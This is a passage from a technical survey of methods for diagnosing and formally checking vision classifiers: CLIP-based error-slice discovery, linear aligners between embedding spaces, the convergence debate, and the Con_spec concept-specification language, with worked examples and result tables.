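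Jain and colleagues also tried to fix the faults, with modest success. For the celebrity faces, they doubled the weight of flagged images during retraining. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.8% for old women and from 56.8% to 59.0% for young men, while overall accuracy barely changed. The flags worked almost as well as the true labels, since using those labels to double the weight of every image from the two groups raised accuracy to 56.9% and 60.0%. Accuracy for these groups was still more than 30 points lower than for the other faces.

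In the test with the depleted kinds, the researchers added 100 images per class from an unused pool. Accuracy on those kinds improved more when they chose the images using the separator than when they chose them at random or by the classifier's lack of confidence. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0% with the separator, compared with 71.2% for random images. They also had an image generator produce 100 pictures per class from captions such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass", and retrained the head of a classifier on them. Accuracy improved on the real images closest to those captions, but fell from 79.1% to 77.8% overall. CLIP selected those real images because nobody had labeled the white cats on grass, so the gain applies to images that CLIP recognizes as white cats on grass.

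### Text as a substitute for images

Domino and failure directions can find an error only if the test images include examples of it. *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) removes this requirement for classifiers made by training only a head on embeddings from CLIP's image encoder. The head also accepts CLIP's text embeddings, so a sentence about a waterbird in a forest can test the classifier in place of a photograph.

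The modality gap might seem to rule this out, because the head never sees a text embedding in training. Zhang and colleagues proved that under certain conditions it makes no difference. Let g = x − y be the gap between an image embedding x and its caption's embedding y, and suppose that g is the same for every pair. Suppose also that all images have the same component along g, so that x = x′ + τg, where τ is a constant and x′ is at right angles to g and averages zero. With W as the head's table of weights, training minimizes the squared distance between Wx and a target e for the correct class, with the targets shifted so that they too average zero. The loss then splits into two parts (E stands for the average over the training images):

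E‖Wx − e‖² = E‖Wx′ − e‖² + τ²‖Wg‖²

The first part does not depend on how W treats the direction g. The second is smallest when Wg = 0, and the usual penalty on large weights pushes the same way. After training, therefore,

Wx = W(y + g) = Wy

and the caption gets exactly the same class scores as the image. Put simply, a component that is identical in every image cannot help to tell the classes apart, so the head learns to ignore it. For example, let an image have the embedding (0.3, 0.1, 0.5) and its caption (0.3, 0.1, −0.5). A class with the weights (2, −1, 0) gives both a score of 0.5.

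The conditions hold only approximately. For photographs and captions from MSCOCO, the gap vectors of individual pairs had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 to the mean gap. Averaging the gap vectors within classes raised this to 0.94. Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear head to detect 80 kinds of object. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was 0.68 on images and 0.54 on captions. Mean-centering raised the caption score to 0.62 and barely changed the image score.

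To diagnose a Waterbirds classifier, they combined 200 species with four places into 800 descriptions and wrote each with 80 templates. The average probability that the classifier gave to the correct class served as an estimate of its accuracy on real images. They then continued training the head on text embeddings for the two error slices, without any new pictures:

| Slice | Accuracy estimated from text | Accuracy on images | Accuracy on images after training on text |
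|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% | 55.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% | 82.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 95.5% | 97.0% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 99.8% | 98.9% |

The repair is much larger than those of Jain and colleagues, though on a different task. A standard training method that requires a background label for every image reached 73.7% accuracy for waterbirds on land and 81.6% for landbirds on water. Text was less useful for a classifier of gender from faces, trained on data in which only 0.3% of the faces were Black. It raised accuracy on Black faces from 90.0% to 90.8%.

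The estimates can also be badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained another classifier only on orange triangles and green squares. The text-based estimates were right that it would fail on green triangles and orange squares, but they put its accuracy on pink triangles at about 50%, when it was actually 98.6%. An error slice found through text therefore needs to be checked on at least a few real images.

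Text makes it easy to change one property and keep the rest. Zhang and colleagues compared descriptions with and without an attribute, averaging over combinations of the others. Adding "ocean" raised the probability of "waterbird" by 0.31, and adding "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19. This is more direct evidence that the classifier relies on the background than a list of mistakes, because the description of the bird stays the same. But someone has to supply the attributes, and textures or orientations are hard to put into words. The method also works only for classifiers built on CLIP or a similar model. *Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger* (2023) addresses two of these limits by using CLIP as a proxy for other classifiers and asking a language model for candidate attributes.

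### Where a model fails and what it represents

When a classifier is trained independently of CLIP, Domino and failure directions use only CLIP's embeddings, the image labels and the classifier's predictions. Two classifiers that make the same mistakes therefore get the same diagnosis, even if they make them for different reasons. Jain and colleagues found that the captions for one ResNet18 also separated easy from hard images for a ResNet50 and a vision transformer, almost as well as captions derived for those models. This suggests that the captions describe the dataset as much as any particular classifier.

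Konforti and colleagues give an example of what such a diagnosis can miss. They studied a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts named concepts and then computes the class from those predictions alone. In one of its error slices, the model mistook landbirds on water for waterbirds. The background alone does not explain these errors, because the model classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. In this slice it had also misjudged the birds' size as "medium", and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The label "landbirds on water" would have described the images correctly but left out the role of size. Konforti and colleagues could see that role only because the model had learned from concept labels and had to base its decision on the concepts it predicted.

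Both groups also looked for error patterns in an ordinary classifier's own embeddings, and found that this worked worse than using CLIP's. In Eyuboglu and colleagues' experiments on photographs, the share of correct images among the top ten was nearly 15 percentage points lower than with CLIP. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, the separator mostly reproduced the classifier's confidence. Because the classifier had fitted its training images perfectly, the separator predicted no mistakes among them, even for the disadvantaged groups. The gap with CLIP was much smaller when the errors came from a correlated attribute, probably because a classifier that relies on an attribute also has to encode it. The classifier's embeddings therefore contain relevant information about spurious features, but unlike CLIP, the classifier has no text encoder to put that information into words.

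## Mapping a vision model's embeddings into CLIP's space

A classifier trained without text can use CLIP's text encoder if its embeddings can be translated into CLIP's space. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) showed that an aligner consisting of a single matrix and an offset translates them surprisingly well. The translated embedding can then be scored for a concept such as "wheels", and the score comes from the classifier's encoder instead of CLIP's image encoder. They call this method text-to-concept.

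### Fitting the aligner

The aligner learns from pictures that have gone through both encoders. Picture i has the embedding z_i in the vision model and t_i in CLIP. The pictures need no labels or captions, because CLIP's embedding is the target. The aligner is h(z) = Wz + b, and the fit chooses the matrix W and the offset b that minimize the average squared error over n pictures:

(1/n) Σ_i ‖Wz_i + b − t_i‖²

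Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = t̄ − Wz̄, where z̄ and t̄ are the average embeddings. Doing the same for W gives

W = [Σ_i (t_i − t̄)(z_i − z̄)ᵀ] [Σ_i (z_i − z̄)(z_i − z̄)ᵀ]⁻¹

The first bracket measures how each number in CLIP's embedding varies with each number in the vision model's. The second corrects for how the vision model's numbers vary with each other. Each row of W holds the coefficients of an ordinary linear regression that predicts one of CLIP's numbers. ResNet50's embedding has 2,048 numbers and that of the CLIP model Moayeri and colleagues used has 512, so this aligner has about a million weights. They fitted it by gradient descent on ImageNet's training pictures instead of using the formula, and six passes over the pictures were enough.

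A toy example has four pictures and two numbers per embedding:

| Picture | Vision model | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (1.2, 0.6) |
| 2 | (1, −1) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (0, 0.8) |
| 4 | (−1, −1) | (0.4, 0.4) |

The vision model's embeddings average zero, so b is simply CLIP's average, (0.6, 0.5). Because the four points form a square, each weight is the average product of one CLIP number and one vision-model number. The first weight is (1.2 + 0.8 − 0 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.4. The complete aligner is

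first CLIP number = 0.4z₁ + 0.6

second CLIP number = −0.1z₁ + 0.2z₂ + 0.5

Suppose the vision model gives a fifth picture the embedding (0.5, −0.5). The aligner maps it to (0.8, 0.35) without using CLIP's image encoder. Mean-centering then gives (0.2, −0.15), which has length 0.25. If the centered concept vectors are (1, 0) for "wheels" and (0, 1) for "ears", the scores are 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 and −0.15 / 0.25 = −0.6.

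Centering on the training pictures also cancels the offset, because h(z) − t̄ = W(z − z̄). The dot product of this vector with a concept vector c equals (Wᵀc) · (z − z̄), so every phrase has a direction Wᵀc in the vision model's space. This direction plays the same role as a concept activation vector. In the toy model, "wheels" has the direction (0.4, 0), so its dot product depends only on the first number of z − z̄.

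Researchers still use the same least-squares aligner. Canizales and colleagues fit one in each direction and check the pair before relying on it. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) and *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) both use an aligner of this kind to describe a classifier's predictions in words.

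### Why the map is kept simple

A more flexible map would fit CLIP's embeddings more closely, but the concept scores might then reflect the vision model less. In the extreme case, if the vision model passed on the pixels unchanged, a flexible enough map could be CLIP's image encoder itself, and the concept scores would be excellent even though the vision model had learned nothing. Moayeri and colleagues chose an affine map because a more complex one could significantly change the meaning of the embeddings.

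Like a linear head, an affine map can only form weighted sums of the embedding's numbers, so if the aligner can extract "wheels" from an embedding, a head could use "wheels" too. We can't tell from similarity scores whether the head does so. In the toy example, the aligner's errors for the first CLIP number are 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and 0.2, which equal 0.2 × z₁ × z₂. A map that could multiply z₁ and z₂ would remove these errors, but its scores would then depend on a product that no linear head can compute.

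Even a linear map may be too flexible. In *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) fitted three kinds of map between independently trained CLIP-like models: an orthogonal map, which can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it, a general linear map, and a small neural network. They fitted the maps on images alone, and the two more flexible maps matched the second model's image embeddings more closely. But when they applied the same maps to text embeddings, the orthogonal map worked best, and the others distorted the relation between images and text. An ordinary classifier probably differs more from CLIP than these models differ from each other, so an orthogonal map might be too rigid for it.

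### Measuring the quality of the map

Moayeri and colleagues used two measures, both on pictures held back from the fit. The first is R², the share of the variation in the target embeddings that the aligner predicts. For one number t in the target embedding and the aligner's prediction t̂,

R² = 1 − Σ_i (t_i − t̂_i)² / Σ_i (t_i − t̄)²

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the aligner does no better than always predicting the average. In the toy example, the squared errors for the first CLIP number add up to 0.16 and its squared deviations from the average add up to 0.80, so R² is 0.8. For the second number, R² is 1.

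The other measure is based on classification. Aligned accuracy is the accuracy of a hybrid classifier made of the source model's encoder, the aligner and the target model's head. Retained accuracy is aligned accuracy divided by the target model's normal accuracy. If the target model scores 75% by itself and the hybrid scores 69%, the retained accuracy is 92%.

The researchers tested 27 models from six families: ordinary ResNets, ResNets trained to resist adversarial changes to images, ResNets trained without labels, vision transformers trained with labels, vision transformers trained without labels, and CLIP models. R² was above 0.6 in many cases and higher between models with the same architecture or training procedure. Many models also retained their accuracy well when mapped to CLIP, although CLIP had learned from different images and from captions. In tests with another target model,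 a fifth of ImageNet's training images was roughly enough to reach full aligned accuracy. Images from only a third of the classes were also roughly enough, which means that the aligner learns more than where each class belongs.

Neither measure guarantees that the mapping preserves a particular concept. An R² of 0.6 leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, and a concept that appears in few pictures contributes little to the total variation. Retained accuracy depends on both the map and the strength of the source encoder. Moayeri and colleagues found that vision transformers trained with labels achieved even better accuracy when their embeddings were mapped into other models' spaces and passed to those models' heads. They attribute this to the transformers' richer embeddings.

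Mapping from CLIP to the other models worked less well than the reverse, mainly because CLIP's embeddings have fewer dimensions than most of theirs. An affine map from CLIP's 512 dimensions can reach at most a 512-dimensional slice of ResNet50's 2,048-dimensional space, so it misses any variation outside that slice. For the same reason, moving CLIP's text embeddings into the vision model's space gave worse results than moving the vision model's embeddings into CLIP's.

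The aligner's target also matters. Moayeri and colleagues tried fitting it to ImageNet's labels by rewarding high similarity between each mapped picture and the name of its class. This improved zero-shot accuracy on tasks related to ImageNet by about 5 percentage points but reduced it on unrelated ones, such as textures and hair color, by about 11. An aligner fitted to labels can discard any information that doesn't help tell the classes apart. The least-squares aligner keeps more, but it is fitted to reproduce CLIP's embedding of the picture, not to preserve the vision model's decisions. For cases where those decisions matter most, the researchers suggest either replacing the labels with the vision model's own predictions or finding, without using any pictures, an aligner that makes CLIP's class vectors reproduce the vision model's head.

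### What the mapped embeddings can do

Zero-shot classification tests the mapped embeddings directly. Moayeri and colleagues used encoders with about 25 million weights, trained only on ImageNet, which is roughly 0.3% of the size of CLIP's training set. The CLIP model that supplied the text embeddings has an image encoder with about 80 million weights. Vision transformers trained without labels reached 85% accuracy at sorting ImageNet pictures into 17 broad categories, such as salamanders and turtles. In a few cases, the smaller encoders beat CLIP's own image encoder.

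In one of these cases, naming colors, most of the encoders did better than CLIP. The test had only 11 plain patches, one per color, so each patch counted for 9 percentage points. On handwritten digits and house numbers, most encoders barely beat guessing, probably because digits help little in recognizing ImageNet's classes. The researchers conclude that vision models learn far more than their training requires. This is plausible, but the aligner had already learned from CLIP's embeddings of ImageNet's training pictures, so some of the skill at grouping such pictures may come from CLIP.

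Moayeri and colleagues checked individual concepts by computing concept scores from ResNet50's mapped embeddings for 28 attributes in the RIVAL10 dataset, including colors. The average AUROC was 0.8. AUROC is the probability that a random picture with the attribute scores higher than a random picture without it, so random guessing gives 0.5. It was at least 0.75 for 72% of the attributes. AUROC was highest for parts of objects, nearly perfect for some, and lowest for colors, despite the good results on plain patches.

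They then trained a linear head to predict the ten classes from the 28 scores alone, which makes a concept bottleneck model without any concept labels. It was 93.8% accurate, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier that used the human attribute labels. The AUROC values are better evidence than this accuracy that each score measures the concept it is named after, because 28 scores that measured other things might also separate the ten classes.

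Such a head is easy to inspect because each concept contributes its weight times its score. The new head misclassified one truck as a ship, and the concept that most favored "ship" over "truck" was "blue". The picture showed a blue sky, and ships usually appear with blue water and sky. This diagnosis applies to the new head, but ResNet50's original head may work differently.

Concept scores can also show how a new dataset differs from the training data. ObjectNet contains photographs taken in people's homes and is difficult for models trained on ImageNet. With ResNet50's mapped embeddings, the scores for "indoors" were clearly higher on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Someone running a classifier could track a list of concepts this way and be warned when the scores for one shift, although a shift does not prove that the concept causes the classifier's errors.

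Moayeri and colleagues also used concept scores to find rare pictures. CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, so they set a separate threshold for each concept. To find skis without snow or people, they looked for pictures that scored at least four standard deviations above average for "skis", two below for "snow" and one below for "human". They sorted the pictures of a class by their score for "in snow" and found examples without the class's usual snow, the kind of test picture that would have exposed the husky classifier.

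### Turning classifier weights into words

Text-to-concept requires someone to choose the phrases. Moayeri and colleagues also tried the reverse, concept-to-text, which starts with a vector and produces a word. They took the row of weights for each ImageNet class from a classifier's head and passed it through the aligner. ZeroCap, a captioning method, then used the resulting vector to steer the language model GPT-2 as it completed the phrase "Image of a" with one word.

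Online workers saw a collage of pictures from the class and judged whether the word was relevant. They accepted 95.1% of the words for ResNet50, 94.5% for a vision transformer trained with labels and 92.2% for one trained without labels. This is a good result for an aligner fitted only on embeddings of pictures, since a row of weights is a different kind of vector. But the test was lenient, because a general word such as "dog" is relevant to every breed, and the correct answer was always the class itself. If the husky classifier's weights for "wolf" produced the word "wolf", the workers would accept it, and the test would not reveal that the classifier relies on snow.

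### Whether different models converge

The hybrid classifiers behind aligned accuracy are a form of model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced in 2015. They joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained linear layer and checked whether the combination still worked. They found that early layers are more interchangeable than later ones, according to the summary in *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). Moayeri and colleagues extended the idea to much more varied models and took the success of their stitching as a sign that these models represent images in similar ways.

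Later work casts doubt on that inference. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) successfully stitched together models with very different biases, and even stitched clustered random noise into a network trained on ImageNet. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that such results occur because ordinary stitching does not test which differences between pictures a model ignores.

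The least-squares aligner has a similar weakness. Suppose an encoder gives all pictures of ships one embedding, all pictures of trucks another, and so on for a handful of classes. The best fit then maps every ship picture to the average of CLIP's embeddings for ship pictures. Since most of these pictures include water, "water" would get a high score even for a ship in a dry dock, although the encoder's embedding contains no information about water. Real encoders keep differences within a class, but the closer a model comes to this extreme, the more its scores reflect how CLIP embeds a typical picture of the class.

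In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) popularized the broader claim that models grow alike. They found that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly agree on which items are similar, and proposed that all such models are converging on a shared representation of reality.

Koepke and colleagues tested the claim with far more data. Their main measure is how much an item's nearest neighbors in one model overlap with its nearest neighbors in another. For a vision model and a language model, the overlap among ten neighbors was 13.5% in a collection of 1,024 captioned pictures, the number used in the original study, but 0.8% in a collection of 15 million. In a small collection, a picture of a car can have the same nearest neighbor in both models because there is only one other car. When there are millions of pictures, the nearest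 neighbor may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a car of the same make in the language model.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some similarity measures give higher values for models with larger embeddings or more layers, even if the models have nothing in common. When the researchers estimated this effect by shuffling the pairs and corrected for it, the overall convergence largely disappeared, but agreement about nearest neighbors remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbors out of about a thousand is still a coarse comparison.

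Other results favor convergence. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, report that the trend continues for newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares the directions that make a model more likely to produce a given word or class. It reports that a single rotation largely matches the directions in vision models to those in language models. A generative vision-language model also reported a different object in one region of a picture after a rotated word vector from a text-only model was added to its internal representation of that region.

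Most of this dispute concerns pictures versus text, whereas the aligner connects two image encoders. CLIP's link between pictures and text comes from training on pairs and does not depend on convergence. Agreement between image encoders is much stronger. In Koepke and colleagues' large collections, neighbor overlaps were 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs of models for the same kind of data, such as CLIP's image encoder and DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels. Herbst and colleagues also find much closer agreement within one kind of data than across kinds. This supports using an aligner, but an overlap of about half means that the models disagree on many details.

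### Testing a faulty model with sentences

*Language-assisted Vision Model Debugger*, from December 2023, reverses the direction of the map. Its purpose is to test a classifier with sentences, as Zhang and colleagues did for heads built on CLIP, but for a classifier with its own encoder. It trains an adapter T that turns CLIP's image embedding of a picture x into the embedding f(x) of the faulty model, by minimizing the average difference

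(1/N) Σ |f(x) − T(CLIP(x))|

The pictures need no labels. After mean-centering, CLIP's text embeddings can go through the same adapter and then into the faulty model's head. The head then classifies the text "a photo of water and landbird" much as the faulty model would classify such a photo.

To find attributes worth testing, the researchers asked Llama 2, a language model, to write image descriptions for the task, and extracted keywords from them. They combined each attribute a with each class y in 80 templates and computed the error gap:

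Δ(y, a) = error rate for class y with attribute a − error rate for class y

If the combination misclassifies 60% of the sentences about landbirds and water but 15% of those about landbirds in general, the gap for water is 0.45. The attributes with the largest gaps are the suspected causes of the errors.

The researchers tried this on three ResNet18 classifiers they had trained on biased data. The first distinguished waterbirds from landbirds. The second recognized blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where blond men made up 1% of the training pictures. The third was trained on NICO++, with each of six broad classes appearing in its usual surroundings 95% of the time. The debugger correctly flagged water for landbirds, forest for waterbirds, and "man" and "beard" for blond hair. It also listed "blue" and "grin" for blond hair, which may reflect other biases or be noise.

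The researchers had CLIP retrieve the ten pictures that best fitted each suspect attribute, and counted how many belonged to a known error slice. The debugger scored 95% for the birds, 100% for the faces and 56% for NICO++. Domino scored 100%, 90% and 27%, but it was tested on ResNet50 classifiers. Random retrieval would give 50% for the birds, and the measure does not penalize false alarms, because it uses only the best match for each known slice. When the researchers removed all the exceptions, such as landbirds on water, from the validation pictures, Domino's score for the birds fell to 75%. The debugger's score stayed at 95%, because it does not need pictures of the failures.

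Pictures were still useful for choosing the attributes. With 100 candidates on NICO++, keywords from automatic captions of real pictures scored 70%, compared with 53% for keywords from the language model.

The adapter is a small neural network because a linear map failed badly. For each group of pictures, the researchers compared the text-based combination's accuracy with the faulty model's. With a linear map, the two differed by an average of 40 percentage points on the birds, 29 on the faces and 65 on NICO++. The best neural adapters reduced these gaps to 5, 4 and 18 points. The number of dimensions cannot explain the failure, since this CLIP model's embeddings have 1,024 dimensions and ResNet18's have 512. The researchers attributed it to a significant difference between the two spaces. A classifier trained for one narrow, biased task may have moved further from CLIP than the ImageNet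 encoders that Moayeri and colleagues studied.

A flexible map is less risky in this direction because the sentences still pass through the faulty model's head, but it may be a poor match for that model. On the face images, only an adapter with two hidden layers and mean-centering came within 4 points, while the others were off by at least 20. Telling a good adapter from a bad one required images with group labels.

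For the repair, the researchers continued training the faulty model's head on sentences. They compared this with training the head on the validation pictures:

| Accuracy | Before | After training on text | After training on pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, worst group | 40.0% | 73.7% | 81.3% |
| Birds, average | 81.4% | 88.2% | 89.0% |
| Faces, worst group | 35.6% | 81.6% | 85.5% |
| Faces, average | 95.7% | 85.4% | 90.6% |
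| NICO++, unusual surroundings | 75.1% | 77.7% | 73.7% |
| NICO++, usual surroundings | 86.7% | 87.0% | 89.7% |

Repairing the head with text achieved most of the gain from using pictures on the first two datasets and did better than pictures in NICO++'s unusual surroundings. For the faces, it lowered average accuracy by 10 points, so it would suit only a user who cares mainly about the worst group. The repair also needed some labeled pictures. During training, the researchers saved the version of the head with the best accuracy on the worst group or in the unusual surroundings, and measuring that accuracy requires pictures with both class and group labels.

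## Writing concept specifications and checking them formally

Concept scores show what a model has encoded about a picture, but someone has to decide what the scores should be. In 2024, Mangal and colleagues proposed writing this expectation as a logical formula, such as "if the classifier predicts truck, wheels score higher than ears". A solver then searches a region of the embedding space for points that violate the formula. If there are none, the formula holds throughout the region, including at points that no test picture maps to.

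### The limits of pixel specifications

Formal verification proves that a property holds for a whole range of inputs, while testing covers only the inputs someone tries. For a neural network f, the property usually consists of a condition P on the input and a condition Q on the output, and the verifier searches for an input x that meets P while f(x) violates Q. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the oldest benchmark, a network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision. The network's five inputs are measurements such as distance and relative speed, so an engineer can express "the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching" as a range for each input and require that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" within those ranges.

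The inputs of a vision model are the brightness values of pixels, and no set of ranges for them amounts to "contains a truck". Specifications for vision models therefore mostly concern robustness. For a given photograph x̂ and small constants ε and δ, the property is

for all x: ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε implies ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ

This test requires that a small change to the pixels change the output only a little. The husky classifier could pass it on every photograph and still rely on snow, because a small change to the pixels doesn't remove the snow.

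Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2023), in *Deeper Notions of Correctness in Image-Based DNNs*, wanted properties about objects, such as "the predicted gender does not depend on hair color". They used a segmentation model to find the hair or face in 8,417 photographs and searched for a tint that changed a classifier's prediction. They found one for 502 photographs when tinting the hair and for 437 when changing the face within a range of skin tones. Each property still depends on a particular photograph and a permitted change to it, so it can't be used to specify which features should make a picture count as a truck.

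*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, an earlier paper by Cheng, Huang and colleagues, came closer. They studied an Audi network that computes where a car should go next from camera images, and wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. They used labeled pictures to train a small extra network to recognize such roads from the values in a layer near the output, and then verified only the layers after it. The proof covers only values within the range that the training pictures produced, so a monitor in the car has to warn when a value falls outside that range. They could not prove the stricter property that the network never suggests going straight on such a road.

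This approach needs labels for every concept, and information about the concept must still be present near the output. The extra network was barely better than chance at detecting traffic in adjacent lanes. Mangal and colleagues avoid the need for labels by replacing the extra network with CLIP's text encoder and an aligner.

### The language Con_spec

Mangal and colleagues call their specification language Con_spec. It has two kinds of basic statement about an image x. A strength predicate, >(x, wheels, ears), or "wheels > ears" for short, means that the first concept is stronger in the image than the second. The statement predict(x, truck) means that the classifier assigns the image to that class. Larger statements combine these with "not", "and" and "or":

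E ::= >(x, con₁, con₂) | predict(x, c) | ¬E | E ∧ E | E ∨ E

"If A, then B" is short for "not A, or B". The rule for trucks is

predict(truck) ⇒ wheels > ears

An image breaks this rule only if the classifier labels it a truck and "wheels" is no stronger than "ears", so any image assigned to another class satisfies the rule automatically.

Rules can also run from concepts to classes. For this purpose, Mangal and colleagues define hasCon(x, con), which means that a concept is stronger than every other concept on the list. Their example concerns a classifier for cats, dogs, birds, cars and trucks:

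hasCon(metallic) ∧ hasCon(wheels) ∧ ¬hasCon(ears) ⇒ predict(truck) ∨ predict(car)

Taken literally, the condition is impossible for any image to meet, because "metallic" would have to be stronger than "wheels" and "wheels" stronger than "metallic". Even a useless classifier would then satisfy the rule. In practice, Mangal and colleagues compare each concept only with concepts irrelevant to the image, so "metallic" and "wheels" each have to be stronger than "ears" but not than each other. Whoever writes the rule therefore has to decide which concepts are irrelevant.

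A strength predicate only ranks concepts, so "wheels > ears" can be true of a truck whose wheels are hidden, as long as "ears" is even weaker.

### How the predicates get their meaning

The language leaves open how to measure a concept's strength. Mangal and colleagues use the concept score of the mapped embedding. If z is the classifier's embedding of an image, Wz + b is the aligner and c is the concept vector from CLIP's text encoder, then

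strength of the concept = cos(Wz + b, c)

The solver has to reason about the classifier and the aligner, which adds only a matrix and an offset. If the score came from CLIP's image encoder instead, the solver would have to reason about that large network as well as the classifier.

The language compares concept scores without mean-centering them. The modality gap adds a constant to each concept's score, and these constants can determine which of two concepts scores higher, regardless of what the picture shows. Canizales and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, later added centering.

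### Leaving the encoder out of the check

An encoder with millions of weights is too large for exhaustive analysis. Mangal and colleagues prove that the check does not need it. For a classifier made of an encoder and a head, a set of images B and a specification e,

e holds for the classifier on every image in B ⇔ e holds for the head on every embedding in enc(B)

where enc(B) is the set of embeddings that the encoder produces from B. The proof rests on the fact that both kinds of basic statement depend on the image only through its embedding. The aligner computes the concept scores from the embedding, and the head computes the prediction from it. A basic statement is therefore true of an image exactly when it is true of the image's embedding, and the same follows for any combination with "not", "and" and "or". Since every embedding in enc(B) comes from at least one image in B, checking all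 the embeddings is the same as checking all the images.

For ResNet18, this leaves the 5,130 weights and offsets of the head and the 262,656 numbers of the aligner.

The theorem doesn't provide enc(B), however. If B is the set of all possible photographs of trucks, nobody knows how to describe its embeddings exactly. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the same difficulty for neural network verification in general, where the inputs a network will receive usually have no precise definition. Mangal and colleagues instead use a box in the embedding space, with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the embedding. If the box contains all of enc(B), a proof for the box covers every image in B. But a counterexample in the box doesn't necessarily show a failure on B, because it may be a list of 512 numbers that no photograph produces.

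### The linear program

To check the rule for trucks, the solver looks for an embedding in the box that the head classifies as a truck although "ears" scores at least as high as "wheels". This would be a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly, if all the conditions were linear inequalities. Cosine similarity is not linear, because it divides by the length of the vector. But both scores belong to the same mapped embedding t = Wz + b, so the condition is

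(t · c_ears) / ‖t‖ ≥ (t · c_wheels) / ‖t‖

where the concept vectors have length 1. Multiplying both sides by ‖t‖ removes it and leaves t · c_ears ≥ t · c_wheels, which is linear in t and therefore in z. The trick works because the language compares concepts with each other. A rule with a fixed threshold, such as "the score for wheels is above 0.25", would keep ‖t‖ and would not be linear. Mean-centering would cause no difficulty, since the length of the centered embedding cancels in the same way.

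Let A_k be the head's row of weights for class k and a_k its offset. The solver then looks for the largest ε that some embedding z can reach under these constraints:

l_i ≤ z_i ≤ u_i for every number i

(A_truck − A_k) · z + a_truck − a_k ≥ 0 for every other class k

t = Wz + b

t · c_ears ≥ ε + t · c_wheels

The first line keeps z in the box, the second makes the prediction "truck", the third applies the aligner, and the fourth requires "ears" to score higher than "wheels" by ε. Mangal and colleagues call ε the violation measure. If it is positive, the solver has found a counterexample. Each problem took at most a few seconds to solve on an ordinary processor. The second line is linear only because ResNet18's head is a single linear layer. A head with several layers would need a more powerful solver.

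The toy aligner from the previous section shows how much the result of a check depends on the box. It maps z to (0.4z₁ + 0.6, −0.1z₁ + 0.2z₂ + 0.5). Let (1, 0) stand for "wheels" and (0, 1) for "ears", and let the head predict "truck" when z₁ is at least 0. The "ears" score minus the "wheels" score is then −0.5z₁ + 0.2z₂ − 0.1.

| Range of z₁ | Range of z₂ | Largest lead of "ears" among predicted trucks | Largest lead anywhere in the box |
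|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| −1 to 1 | −1 to 0.4 | −0.02 | 0.48 |
| 0.4 to 1 | −1 to 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

In the first box, the rule fails at z = (0, 1), which maps to (0.6, 0.7). It holds in the other two boxes. In the second, "ears" can score much higher than "wheels", but only where the head doesn't predict "truck", so the proof connects the head's decision to the concepts. In the third, "wheels" scores higher than "ears" everywhere, so the rule would hold with any head and the proof doesn't show how the classifier decides.

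For a given difference in cosine similarity, ε grows with the length of the embedding. In the same example, "ears" leads by 0.10 in the program's units at (0.6, 0.7), but the cosine similarities differ by 0.11 because the vector's length is 0.92.

Without a box, such a rule would almost always fail for ResNet18. The prediction "truck" depends on nine differences between the truck score and the other class scores, while the embedding has 512 numbers. The embedding can therefore move in at least 503 independent directions without changing any of those differences. If one of these directions changes the comparison between "wheels" and "ears", moving far enough along it reverses the comparison while the prediction stays "truck".

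### Which predicates held on real pictures

For the case study, Mangal and colleagues used a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, with a head trained on RIVAL10. Its accuracy on RIVAL10's test images was 96.73%. The CLIP model, which used a ViT-B/16 vision transformer as its image encoder, reached 98.79% by zero-shot classification. The aligner, fitted on RIVAL10's training images, had an R² of 0.786 on the test images.

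The 18 attributes served as concepts. An attribute counted as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training pictures had it. Each pair of a relevant and an irrelevant concept then gave one strength predicate that should hold for the class. The lists appear in Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, which uses the same classifier and much the same setup:

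| Class | Relevant concepts | Predicates |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | wheels, text, metallic, rectangular, long, tall | 6 × 12 = 72 |
| Car | wheels, metallic, rectangular | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| Plane | wings, metallic, long, tall | 4 × 14 = 56 |
| Ship | metallic, rectangular, wet, long, tall | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| Cat | ears, colored eyes, hairy | 3 × 15 = 45 |
| Dog | long snout, floppy ears, ears, hairy | 4 × 14 = 56 |
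| Equine | long snout, ears, tail, mane, hairy | 5 × 13 = 65 |
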